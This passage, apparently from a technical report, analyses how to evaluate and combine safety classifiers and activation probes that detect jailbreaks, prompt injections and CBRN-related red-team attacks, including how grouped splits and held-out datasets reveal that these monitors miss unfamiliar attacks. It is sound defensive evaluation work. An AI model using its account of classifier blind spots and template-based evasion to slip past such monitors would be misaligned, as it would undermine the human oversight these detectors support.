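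Existing guard models provide only weak evidence about the effect of size. Harsh and colleagues (2026) compared 14 open models with 110 million to 20 billion weights and found a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.48) between the logarithm of model size and the share of harmful samples caught. They describe the relationship as negligible but also call it "inverse" at one point, although the coefficient is positive. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so larger models could be moderately worse or considerably better at catching harmful samples.

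Besides size, the models also differ in developer, training data and definition of harm, and they were not compared at the same false-positive rate. The two largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard, missed 75% and 67% of the harmful samples. By the study's figures, they also flagged only about 21% and 27% of the harmless ones, compared with 46% for Qwen Guard, which caught the most harmful samples. Harsh and colleagues suspect that the developers of larger models chose more conservative thresholds. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and compare them at equal false-positive rates.

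### Combining classifiers

Averaging the scores of several classifiers reduces variance without making any of them less flexible. If the errors of two classifiers each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore removes 25% of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, but only 5% when it is 0.9.

A modest reduction in variance can greatly reduce the number of missed attacks when the developer allows very few false positives. Suppose that harmless messages should score 0 and a certain kind of attack should score 4, and that each classifier adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. To flag only 0.1% of harmless messages, a single classifier needs a threshold of 3.09, and it misses 18% of the attacks. Averaging two such classifiers reduces the share missed to 16% if their errors have a correlation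 of 0.9, and to 6% if the correlation is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging lowers the highest scores among harmless messages enough for the developer to use a threshold of 2.68. It also makes the attacks' scores vary less, so fewer of them fall below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of this kind with three classifiers: a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a "small" classifier they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an "extra-small" one about a third of that size. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data tried to get information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set the threshold for each classifier and each pair to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

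The probe combined with the small classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Pairing the small classifier with the extra-small one brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores were also less rank-correlated with the small classifier's scores than the extra-small classifier's were, even though all three had the same training distribution. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe detects signals that the other two do not, which is plausible because its input is the main model's activations rather than the text given to the classifiers.

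The formula above fits this result, but the experiment doesn't show that lower correlation was the only cause. The probe also outperformed the extra-small classifier when each was used alone. The researchers measured the correlation between scores rather than between errors, and two accurate classifiers will have correlated scores because some attacks are more obviously harmful than others. They also chose each pair's weighting on the test data. Two classifiers that read different inputs probably have different biases, which can partly cancel. Averaging copies of the same probe trained from different random starting points would cancel much less bias.

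Ensembles have a drawback under Domingos's decomposition. As a developer adds classifiers trained in the same way, their majority vote approaches the main prediction. The vote then catches the plain message from the earlier example nearly every time and misses the disguised one nearly every time. Only a classifier that usually catches the disguised message can change the result for that message.

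### Training on examples written to fool a model

Developers can try to reduce bias by collecting examples where the current classifier fails. Red-teaming a guarded system does this automatically, because red-teamers keep trying until an attack gets through. Two experiments from 2021 tested the idea on ordinary language tasks, with models that are small by current standards.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either in the normal way or with a bonus for each question that a model got wrong. They then trained new models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but usually did worse on 12 data sets from other sources. A model called BERT did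 significantly better on nine of those 12 when trained on normal questions, and by more than ten percentage points on six.

The adversarial questions covered a different part of the task. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers with a bonus at stake wrote fewer of those and more that required numerical reasoning. A model trained on their questions therefore got more practice where its predecessor had been weak and less elsewhere. Training sets of only successful adversarial questions were also worse than random samples of all the questions the adversarial group wrote. For BERT, the random sample gave higher average accuracy on all 12 outside data sets. A developer who throws away failed attacks may likewise end up with a less accurate classifier.

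In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked whether more rounds would change the result. Workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs, over 20 rounds of 550 statements. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set contained about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model to fool.

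After four rounds, the data from workers who saw no model gave the best results. By round 20, the order had reversed. Training on the data from the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than training on the no-model data, although it contained fewer usable statements (6,911 compared with 7,684). Each time the researchers closed one gap, workers had to find another, and their statements became more varied in vocabulary and grammar. A single round can concentrate the data on one weakness, but many rounds can cover most of a task. The task's small size helped, because the training and test statements concerned the same ten paragraphs, while inputs to an open-ended chatbot are not limited in this way.

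Neither experiment involved harmful content, but Kaushik and colleagues' mixed result may still apply to safety classifiers. Better performance on adversarial test sets matters more when many harmful inputs come from people trying to evade detection. Worse performance on ordinary data can mean false positives. Developers can guard against that by keeping ordinary messages in the training set. When Kaushik and colleagues added the adversarial questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, the gap narrowed on some data sets, though it did not close on every one.

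More recently, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests adversarial training on detectors directly. It trains a detector on altered examples, either by perturbing the detector's internal features or by having a language model paraphrase the text. It then varies the strength of this training and plots attack success against the usefulness of the protected system, for both static and adaptive attacks. Paraphrases stay close to existing attacks, whereas the people Wallace and colleagues paid to fool the latest model may come up with new ones.

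### When the mix of messages changes

All the calculations so far concern one message or one kind of message. To get a single figure for a classifier, Rosset and Tibshirani average the squared bias and the variance over new inputs, which they assume come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A change in the mix of messages changes the weights in both averages, as it did for the miss rate in the earlier role-play attack example.

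A change in the weights can reverse a ranking. In the guard-model comparison, Qwen Guard caught 80% of the harmful samples from a large collection of toxic web text, and a model called WildGuard caught 67%. On StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that AI systems should refuse, Qwen Guard caught 55% and WildGuard all of them. StrongREJECT supplied only 154 of the 43,393 harmful samples, so it had almost no influence on the overall ranking, which Qwen Guard led. In a mixture of just these two sources, WildGuard would catch more as soon as StrongREJECT's share exceeded about 23%. (WildGuard flagged 41% of the harmless samples, slightly fewer than Qwen Guard.)

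The same can happen with a developer's choice of flexibility. Suppose that a heavily regularised probe makes slightly more mistakes on familiar attacks than a flexible one but far fewer on unfamiliar ones. The flexible probe will score better on validation data that consist mostly of familiar attacks. The decomposition does not establish whether simple probes generally perform better on unseen data sets, so that has to be tested empirically.

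Reweighting also assumes that the correct label for each message stays the same. If a developer changes its policy on what counts as harmful, π changes, and a classifier that was unbiased on a message may become biased even if its score stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues argue more broadly that, without further assumptions, nobody can learn a classifier that is robust to distribution shift.

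## Why the winning candidate looks better than it is

The developer in the running example compares 50 candidates on the same 400 harmful validation exchanges. For a candidate picked in advance, the miss rate on those exchanges is an unbiased estimate of its miss rate on fresh exchanges from the same source. But the estimate for the candidate with the lowest miss rate is too low on average, because luck partly determines which candidate has the lowest rate. The size of this shortfall is called selection optimism.

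### The lowest of fifty noisy errors

Suppose all 50 candidates have a true miss rate of 5% and the same false-positive rate, so the developer compares them on misses alone. Each candidate misses 20 of the 400 exchanges on average. The standard error of a measured miss rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 1.09 percentage points, so by chance some candidates will miss 15 exchanges and others 25.

If the measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 50 lies on average 2.25 standard errors below the true value. The winner therefore appears to miss about 5 − 2.25 × 1.09, or 2.5%, of harmful exchanges. (The normal curve exaggerates slightly, because counts of rare events are skewed. The exact binomial calculation gives an average of 10.9 misses, or 2.7%.)

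The same classifier will miss about 20 of the 400 test exchanges. A developer who sees the miss rate nearly double between validation and test might look for a bug, even though chance explains the whole difference.

Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the one with the lowest validation error does help. Suppose the true miss rates are normally distributed around 5% with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's true miss rate then averages about 3.5%, compared with 5% for a candidate picked at random. But the winner also tends to have been lucky on the validation set, where its miss rate averages about 1.7%, so the selection optimism is still 1.8 points.

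When the candidates are equally good, the size of the effect depends on how many there are, how many exchanges the developer tests them on, and how similar their mistakes are. The table uses the normal approximation to estimate the winner's average apparent miss rate when every candidate's true miss rate is 5%.

| Candidates | 400 exchanges, independent errors | 1,600 exchanges, independent errors | 400 exchanges, correlation 0.9 |
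|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

Four times as many validation exchanges halve the selection optimism. Going from 50 candidates to 1,000 increases it by less than half.

The last column is probably closest to practice. If two candidates each miss 20 exchanges and 18 of those are the same, their errors have a correlation of about 0.9, so most of the luck in their scores is shared. For example, a validation set that happens to contain few difficult attacks makes all the candidates look better without favouring any of them. Only the luck they don't share can affect which one wins, and if every pair has a correlation of ρ, selection optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The shared luck still makes the measured error uncertain, but does not bias it.

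Mania et al. (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proved that overfitting to a reused test set is smaller when models make similar predictions. They also found that models built for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Fifty copies of one probe trained from different random starting points are probably similar in the same way. A pool that mixes probes with fine-tuned language models is more varied, which helps when building ensembles but increases the role of luck in which candidate wins.

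### When tuning makes the classifier worse

Besides distorting the reported error, tuning against a noisy validation error can leave the developer with a worse classifier, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known distribution. On each one, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error. On average, the cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted quirks of the 64 examples.

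Cawley and Talbot attribute the winning candidate's overly good result to variance in the selection criterion, the number the developer minimises. A criterion that is two points too high for every candidate still identifies the best one, but an unbiased criterion that varies a lot between samples often doesn't. Low variance therefore matters at least as much as low bias when choosing a model.

Tuning more settings can make a classifier worse. On 13 benchmark data sets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that used one scale for all its inputs with a version that used a separate scale for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not have been worse. But it was significantly better on one data set and significantly worse on most. On a data set called "heart", with 170 training examples and 13 inputs, the second version had a test error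 of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the first, even though it scored better on the criterion used for selection.

A developer who combines classifiers has many settings to tune, and tuning all of them on 800 validation exchanges may produce a system that works well on those exchanges but poorly on most others.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation counts the choice among candidates as part of training. With all 8,000 exchanges of the running example, it works as follows:

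1. Divide the exchanges into ten parts of 800 and set one part aside.
2. On the other 7,200, cross-validate all 50 configurations and pick the one with the lowest error.
3. Retrain that configuration on the 7,200 exchanges and measure its error on the 800.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts set aside, and average the ten errors.

Each round tests its winner on exchanges that were not used to select it, so selection does not bias the average error downward. The ten rounds may have different winners, so the average estimates the error of the procedure of training 50 candidates and keeping the best. The developer runs that procedure once more on all the data to get the classifier to deploy. Picking the round with the lowest outer error would bring the bias back.

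The method's ten rounds take 5,010 training runs if step 2 uses ten-fold cross-validation. That may be acceptable for a probe but not for a fine-tuned language model. Using a single validation split in step 2 reduces the number to 510.

Tuning a classifier once on all the data and then cross-validating with the settings fixed is a common shortcut that can understate its error. When Cawley and Talbot compared this with tuning separately in each fold, the shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though they tuned only two settings. Some of these gaps were as large as the usual differences between competing classifiers. When they tested another common shortcut, the bias was significantly larger for one type of classifier than for another on five data sets. Because the bias can differ between classifiers, it can change their ranking even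 if they all go through the same flawed procedure.

(Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for something else, a way to widen the confidence intervals that ordinary cross-validation makes too narrow. Their method does not correct for tuning.)

### The one-standard-error rule

To choose a candidate with the one-standard-error rule, the developer finds the lowest validation error, adds one standard error, and picks the simplest candidate whose error is no higher than that limit. If the candidate with the lowest error misses 11 of 400 exchanges, its miss rate is 2.75% and the standard error is 0.82 points, so any candidate with 14 misses or fewer qualifies. Among 50 equally good candidates with independent errors, about five will qualify. The simplest might be the probe that reads the fewest layers or the one with the heaviest penalty on large weights.

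This rule stops the developer from choosing a complicated candidate because of a small lucky difference. It doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate's error, because every candidate below the limit is there partly through luck. It also requires the developer to rank the candidates by simplicity beforehand. For large neural networks that ranking is debatable, since double descent means that fewer weights do not always give lower variance.

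The usual standard error can also overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two candidates. In the earlier example, two candidates each miss 20 exchanges and share 18 of those misses, so they disagree on only four exchanges. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 if their errors were independent. A paired comparison, which looks only at the exchanges where the candidates disagree, can detect real improvements that are too small to count under the one-standard-error rule.

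### A test set used once

The simplest remedy for the biased estimate is a test set that the developer uses only once. The developer sets the test exchanges aside before training starts. After choosing a candidate on the validation set, the developer writes down which classifier, threshold and scoring method the test will use, runs the test, and reports the result even if it is disappointing. Testing the runner-up as well would turn the test set into a second validation set.

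In the running example, the test would probably show about 20 misses in 400. That estimate is unbiased but imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 3% to 8%.

A rule for choosing between classifiers also needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to design it. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a rule for picking image classifiers for use on unfamiliar kinds of images. He designed it on two benchmarks while looking at the final results, then froze it and tested it on two others. Across the 14 new target domains, the rule changed accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points compared with ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. If he had reported only the first two benchmarks, readers couldn't have known whether the results would carry over to new ones.

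### How a test set leaks

Most developers can't build a new test set for every release, so they reuse the old one, and each result influences what they try next. If a developer fixes all the candidates in advance, the number of test examples needed to estimate their performance to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This guarantee no longer holds when the candidates depend on earlier results.

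*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a competitor who submits random lists of labels, learns each list's score, keeps the lists that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 800 test exchanges and 200 random lists, the best single list would appear to be right about 55% of the time, and the majority vote about 61%. On new exchanges, both would be right half the time. The apparent gain from picking the best of k lists grows roughly with √(log k), while the apparent gain from combining them grows with √k.

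Developers do not submit random labels, but they do something similar when they keep each change that improved the test score and combine the changes in the next version. (An attacker who sees a classifier's decisions can use that feedback too.)

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes the reusable holdout, a remedy they introduced in 2015. The developer may do anything with the training data but can consult the holdout data only through an algorithm. When the developer submits a candidate, the algorithm compares the candidate's error on the two sets. If the errors are close, it only confirms the training error; otherwise, it returns the holdout error with random noise added.

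The method borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the probability of an answer. Because of this limit, the developer cannot learn enough about particular examples to overfit them. With n holdout examples, the method can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n².

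The method gives less information per question and needs large holdout sets, because its guarantees describe how errors scale and are weak for a few hundred examples. When a fine-tuned language model has memorised its training labels, nearly every question about it also reveals a gap between its training and holdout results, which uses up part of the allowance. A developer could avoid this by comparing the holdout set with the validation set instead of the training set.

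Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm keeps track of only the best leaderboard score so far. If a new candidate's test error beats the previous best by a set margin, the algorithm rounds and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so competitors learn almost nothing about the test set from most submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on a test set of n examples, the published best score is off by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if a competitor is trying to exploit the algorithm. On an ordinary leaderboard, the inaccuracy of the best score can grow with √(k/n).

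The drawback of the Ladder is that the developer gets no score for a candidate that isn't clearly better, so small real improvements go unnoticed. The formal guarantee is also weak for small test sets. Leaving aside the constant, the error bound is about 0.29 for 50 submissions and 400 exchanges, which is too large to be useful when the miss rate is 5%. In simulations with 4,000 labels, however, the Ladder's score stayed close to the true value even when Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to it. The guarantee also assumes one account per competitor. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which would matter if several teams in a company each had their own access.

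### Why reuse did little harm on Kaggle and ImageNet

By 2019, Recht and colleagues had collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular image benchmarks, to check how much damage test-set reuse had done. They found that both benchmarks were still good measures of progress after years of heavy use.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covers 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits every test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part decides the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part should make private scores clearly lower than public ones. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were usually very close. Even among the top 10% of submissions, any overfitting typically lowered the private score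 by less than one percentage point.

One likely reason is that the models are similar. Blum and Hardt noticed that the 50 best entries in a Kaggle photo competition failed on roughly the same examples. They also suggested that people who use a test set only to check whether a new version is clearly better are, in effect, applying the Ladder algorithm by hand.

These results probably don't carry over to red-team data. The four most popular accuracy competitions had public test sets of between 3,171 and several hundred thousand examples, compared with 800 in the running example. Roelofs and colleagues found three exceptions. One competition had only 90 public test examples, another didn't split its data randomly, and in the third the roughly 4,000 test examples were brain recordings from just seven people. A red-team test set may be small and come from a few dozen authors, so it is more like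 these three than the other competitions.

Kaggle competitors also have a reason to distrust a lucky public score, because their scores on private data decide who wins. A developer who reports a score from the reused test set lacks that incentive.

### When test examples enter the training data

Prompts from public safety benchmarks can also end up in a classifier's training data. Because the prompts are on the web, the language model that a developer fine-tunes may already have been trained on them. Red-teamers may copy them, and a model trained on them may reproduce them when it generates synthetic attacks. Researchers who compared guard models suspect that this benchmark contamination has inflated some published scores.

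Even if a developer trains only one classifier and tests it once, the result can be biased by contamination, the presence of test examples in the training data, because the classifier may have memorised the answers. Withholding the labels offers little protection if every prompt in the benchmark is harmful, since anyone who knows that a prompt comes from the benchmark also knows its label.

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of new attacks of the kind a benchmark contains, but 40% of the benchmark's prompts were in its training data and it catches all of those. It will miss only 12% of the benchmark, and so look better than a rival that has never seen the benchmark and misses 15% of new attacks. Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout can correct this, because they limit only what developers learn from test scores, and this leak comes through the training data. Developers can search the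 training data for copies and close paraphrases, or write new test prompts after training and keep them private.

### A weight tuned on the test set

For each pair of classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the result at the weight that let the fewest attacks through on its test set of about 7,000 exchanges. The bias from this choice was probably small, because similar weights, such as 0.50 and 0.55, lead to the same decision on nearly every exchange. If about 1% of attacks get through, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points for 7,000 independent exchanges. If the measured rates at different weights have a correlation of 0.99, searching 50 equally good weights would lower the measured rate by only about 0.03 points. The bias may be somewhat larger, because exchanges by the same red-teamer are not independent.

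Comparing the tuned weight with equal weights is a more direct check, because choosing equal weights requires no data. If the tuned weight is truly at least as good as equal weights, its expected selection optimism is at most the expected gap between their measured results. Cunningham and colleagues found a small gap for the pairs that included a probe. The production system uses weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

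Besides the weight, Cunningham and colleagues compared different loss functions, numbers of layers and smoothing-window lengths on these data. If those results guided the probe's design, each choice inflated its measured performance somewhat. The researchers warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on limited test cases, and they tested the production system with new red-teaming.

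### Which error the remedies recover

In the running example, nested cross-validation or a locked test set would replace the misleading 2.5% with an estimate centred on 5%, the share the classifier would miss if the same 40 red-teamers wrote more exchanges in the same way. The guarantees for the reusable holdout and the Ladder also assume a fixed distribution, and Roelofs and colleagues explicitly left distribution shift out of their study. If next month's attackers use other methods, the true miss rate could be 5% or 50%, and none of these remedies would detect the difference.

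## When test examples share authors and templates with training examples

When the developer in the running example splits each red-teamer's 100 exchanges at random, the training set contains about 80 exchanges by the same person who wrote each test exchange. But most of next month's attackers will have written none of the training data.

Templates cause a similar problem. Red-teamers who find an approach that works tend to reuse it with another request or slightly different wording. If an attack has five variants and 80% of the data go to training, the chance that none of the other four variants of a test example are in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A classifier can catch nearly all such test examples by memorising the template.

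A large set of prompts may contain little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that read a model's activations, found that the released prompts of one attack family all shared the same request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. The paper replaced them with 850 distinct requests, but these still share one template, so they test a detector on new requests but not on a new attack method.

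### When a random split is the right one

A random split can still be valid when the data are correlated. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove that cross-validation is unbiased if each held-out part relates to the rest of the data in the same way that future data will relate to the training data. The developer's random split would meet this condition if the same 40 red-teamers wrote all of next month's attacks.

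When test examples share authors with training examples, test error underestimates the error on new authors. Training error is too low for a similar reason, because the model's predictions covary with the labels used to score them. A held-out exchange's label plays no part in training, but the labels of its author's other exchanges do, and they tend to resemble it. The model's prediction for the held-out exchange therefore still varies with its label, which would not happen if its author had no exchanges in the training set.

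Suppose harm ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from differences between authors. If a model can recognise an author's style, it can predict that author's average rating from that author's 80 training exchanges. Its mean squared error in a random split is then 0.7 + 0.7/80, or about 0.71. For an author who isn't in the training data, it can only predict the overall average, and its error is about 1.01.

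Rabinowicz and Rosset estimate this bias and add it to the cross-validated error. Their correction applies to squared error and is easiest to calculate when each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, as in ridge regression. For a fine-tuned language model, changing the split is simpler.

### Four ways to group the data

A grouped split puts all examples with a shared origin in the same set. The developer in the running example could use examples from 32 red-teamers for training, from four others for validation and from another four for testing. Developers can also group examples by attack family, source dataset or red-team round, but each choice still allows training examples to resemble test examples in some ways.

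| Grouping | What the test set contains | What both sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Exchanges by people who wrote none of the training data | Templates that red-teamers copied from each other |
| Attack family | Attacks that use a method absent from training | Authors and underlying requests |
| Source dataset | Everything from one collection | Text that several collections copied from one place |
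| Red-team round | Everything from a later round | Returning red-teamers and old templates |

Datasets with different names can have a common source. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a detector on one public dataset and tested it on 200 prompts, half of them attacks from a second collection. The first dataset's attacks had also come from that collection. The paper describes the test as distinct from the training data, but its attacks are new examples from the same source.

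Developers can also group examples too finely when splitting them into training and test sets. Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, attacks that slip instructions into text an AI system reads, in *PIDS-Bench*. They kept all paraphrases of an original example in the same set, so a detector could not recognise a test example as a reworded training example. But the examples in both sets still came from the same collections.

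One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on the held-out data, where F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. But it also flagged about a third of 872 harmless security-related prompts from other public sources. When Shire and Kim added difficult harmless examples to the training data, false positives nearly disappeared on test prompts written in a similar way but remained common on the prompts from other sources. Harmless examples therefore also need to be grouped, so that similarly written prompts don't end up in both the training and test sets.

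To group by both author and template, a developer has to put any two exchanges that share either one on the same side of the train-test split. If red-teamers borrow freely from each other, this rule can link nearly all the exchanges into one group, which leaves no useful way to split them. The developer then has to decide whether testing on new authors or new templates matters more, or run a separate test for each.

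### What grouping reveals about precision

A grouped split removes the bias from shared authors, but the test set still contains little independent information, because a classifier that misses one of an author's attacks is more likely to miss that author's other attacks. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two exchanges by the same author.

When each author contributes m exchanges, the variance of the measured miss rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent exchanges, where ρ is the correlation between misses on two exchanges by the same author. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. The 1 comes from each exchange's own variance, and the (m − 1)ρ comes from its covariance with the author's other m − 1 exchanges.

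We assume that ρ is 0.3. With 100 exchanges per red-teamer, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 400 exchanges by four held-out red-teamers therefore carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. The table compares this test set with others at a true miss rate of 5%.

| Harmful test exchanges | Equivalent independent exchanges | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
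| 400, all independent | 400 | 1.09 |
| 400 by 4 new red-teamers | 13 | 6.0 |
| 400 by 40 new red-teamers | 108 | 2.1 |
| All 4,000 by 40 red-teamers, in grouped cross-validation | 130 | 1.9 |

In the last row, the developer trains ten classifiers, holding out a different four red-teamers each time, so that each person's exchanges serve as test data once. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than 1.9 points, because the ten classifiers share most of their training data.

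A correlation of 0.3 implies large differences between authors. If the classifier's miss rate varies across authors according to a beta distribution, about 62% of red-teamers would get nothing past it in 100 attempts, while a few would succeed often. Four held-out red-teamers with 100 attempts each would have a 15% chance of producing no misses, and the developer might conclude that the classifier was nearly perfect. With 400 independent exchanges, that chance would be about one in a billion.

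Collecting more attacks from the same people barely improves a test set's precision. If the four held-out red-teamers wrote 200 exchanges each instead of 100, the equivalent number of independent exchanges would rise from 13.0 to 13.2, and no number of exchanges from them could raise it above 4/0.3, or 13.3. Ten exchanges from each of 40 new people would improve precision far more. Developers usually count the exchanges in a test set, but the number of authors is a better guide to its precision.

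A test set carries even less information about new authors when a few people wrote most of it. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. With a within-author correlation of ρ = 0.3, the full set would tell us as much about new authors as at most 260 independent attacks.

The standard error depends heavily on the assumed ρ of 0.3. With ρ = 0.05, it would be 2.7 points instead of 6.0 for four held-out red-teamers. A developer can estimate ρ from how much miss rates vary between red-teamers, though four are too few for this. The correlation also depends on the classifier, because one that has learned to catch a particular person's favourite method will make fewer clustered mistakes.

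Going back to a random split would not recover the lost precision, because its standard error of 1.09 points describes uncertainty about the 40 people already in the data and does not account for how the next 40 would differ.

### Holding out whole datasets

The most detailed comparison of random and grouped splits for this kind of classifier is *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information, along with ordinary emails and instructions. He merged one small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 to hold out.

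His main classifier was a linear probe on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. It had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which mixed all the datasets. On official test sets from six of the same datasets, the AUC was 0.997, so conventional testing did not reveal a problem.

Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one held out. The AUC for the combined predictions was 0.912, which means the chance that a random malicious sample scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. He found a similar pattern with three other models.

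| Model the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. Cross-validation also did not show which model was better to read, since all four scores were within 0.003 of each other.

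The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. For the six with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points lower when Fomin held out the whole dataset. It fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. On the Enron emails, which are all harmless, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the individual gaps are approximate.

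It was also hard to predict which datasets would be difficult. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. It caught 99% of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Holding out a single dataset is an easier test than holding out every dataset in the same attack category. When Fomin held out whole categories, the combined AUC fell by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because the probe could no longer train on either AdvBench or HarmBench when tested on the other.

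### What the probes may have learned

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. When it used the raw activations instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

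Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from. It could learn that text formatted like an office email is harmless without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut works in cross-validation because the same datasets appear in both the training and test splits.

A probe may not use a shortcut even when one is available. Fomin counted how many of the 50 sparse features with the largest weights lost more than half their weight when he held out any one of the datasets. The share was 28% for Llama and 44% for Gemma, although the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Removing the 14 suspect Llama features hardly changed AUC because other features compensated, so he does not claim that these features caused the gap.

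On unfamiliar datasets, more flexible classifiers had lower AUCs than a linear probe on Llama's raw activations. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.841 for a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units on the same activations and 0.838 for a linear probe on the much longer list of sparse features. But the neural network's accuracy was less than two points below the linear probe's (80.1% versus 81.8%), and it did better on several datasets. On Gemma, sparse features gave higher accuracy than raw activations (76.2% versus 68.3%). These results do not establish a general advantage for simple probes. Whether held-out groups are also a good basis for choosing between models is a separate question.

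Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall performance on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Train on features from which a second classifier cannot easily identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
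| Weight samples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless samples within datasets | 0.0 |
| Set 22 suspect sparse features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. Removing 16 random directions lowered the result by only 0.02 points, so the 16 directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about harm. Removing those 16 raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34 points on the tool injections. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and he says a better setting of the first one may exist.

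### How far to trust the gap

Single-class datasets make shortcuts unusually easy, but they cannot explain the whole effect. Fomin checked this by looking only at datasets with both kinds of sample. Excluding one that was 95% malicious, the remaining five still had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points.

The combined AUC has another weakness. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may use different scales. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so part of the fall in AUC could come from comparing scores that do not mean the same thing. Within the six mixed datasets, where this problem does not arise, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. (A developer who deploys one threshold for all traffic would suffer from inconsistent scales anyway.)

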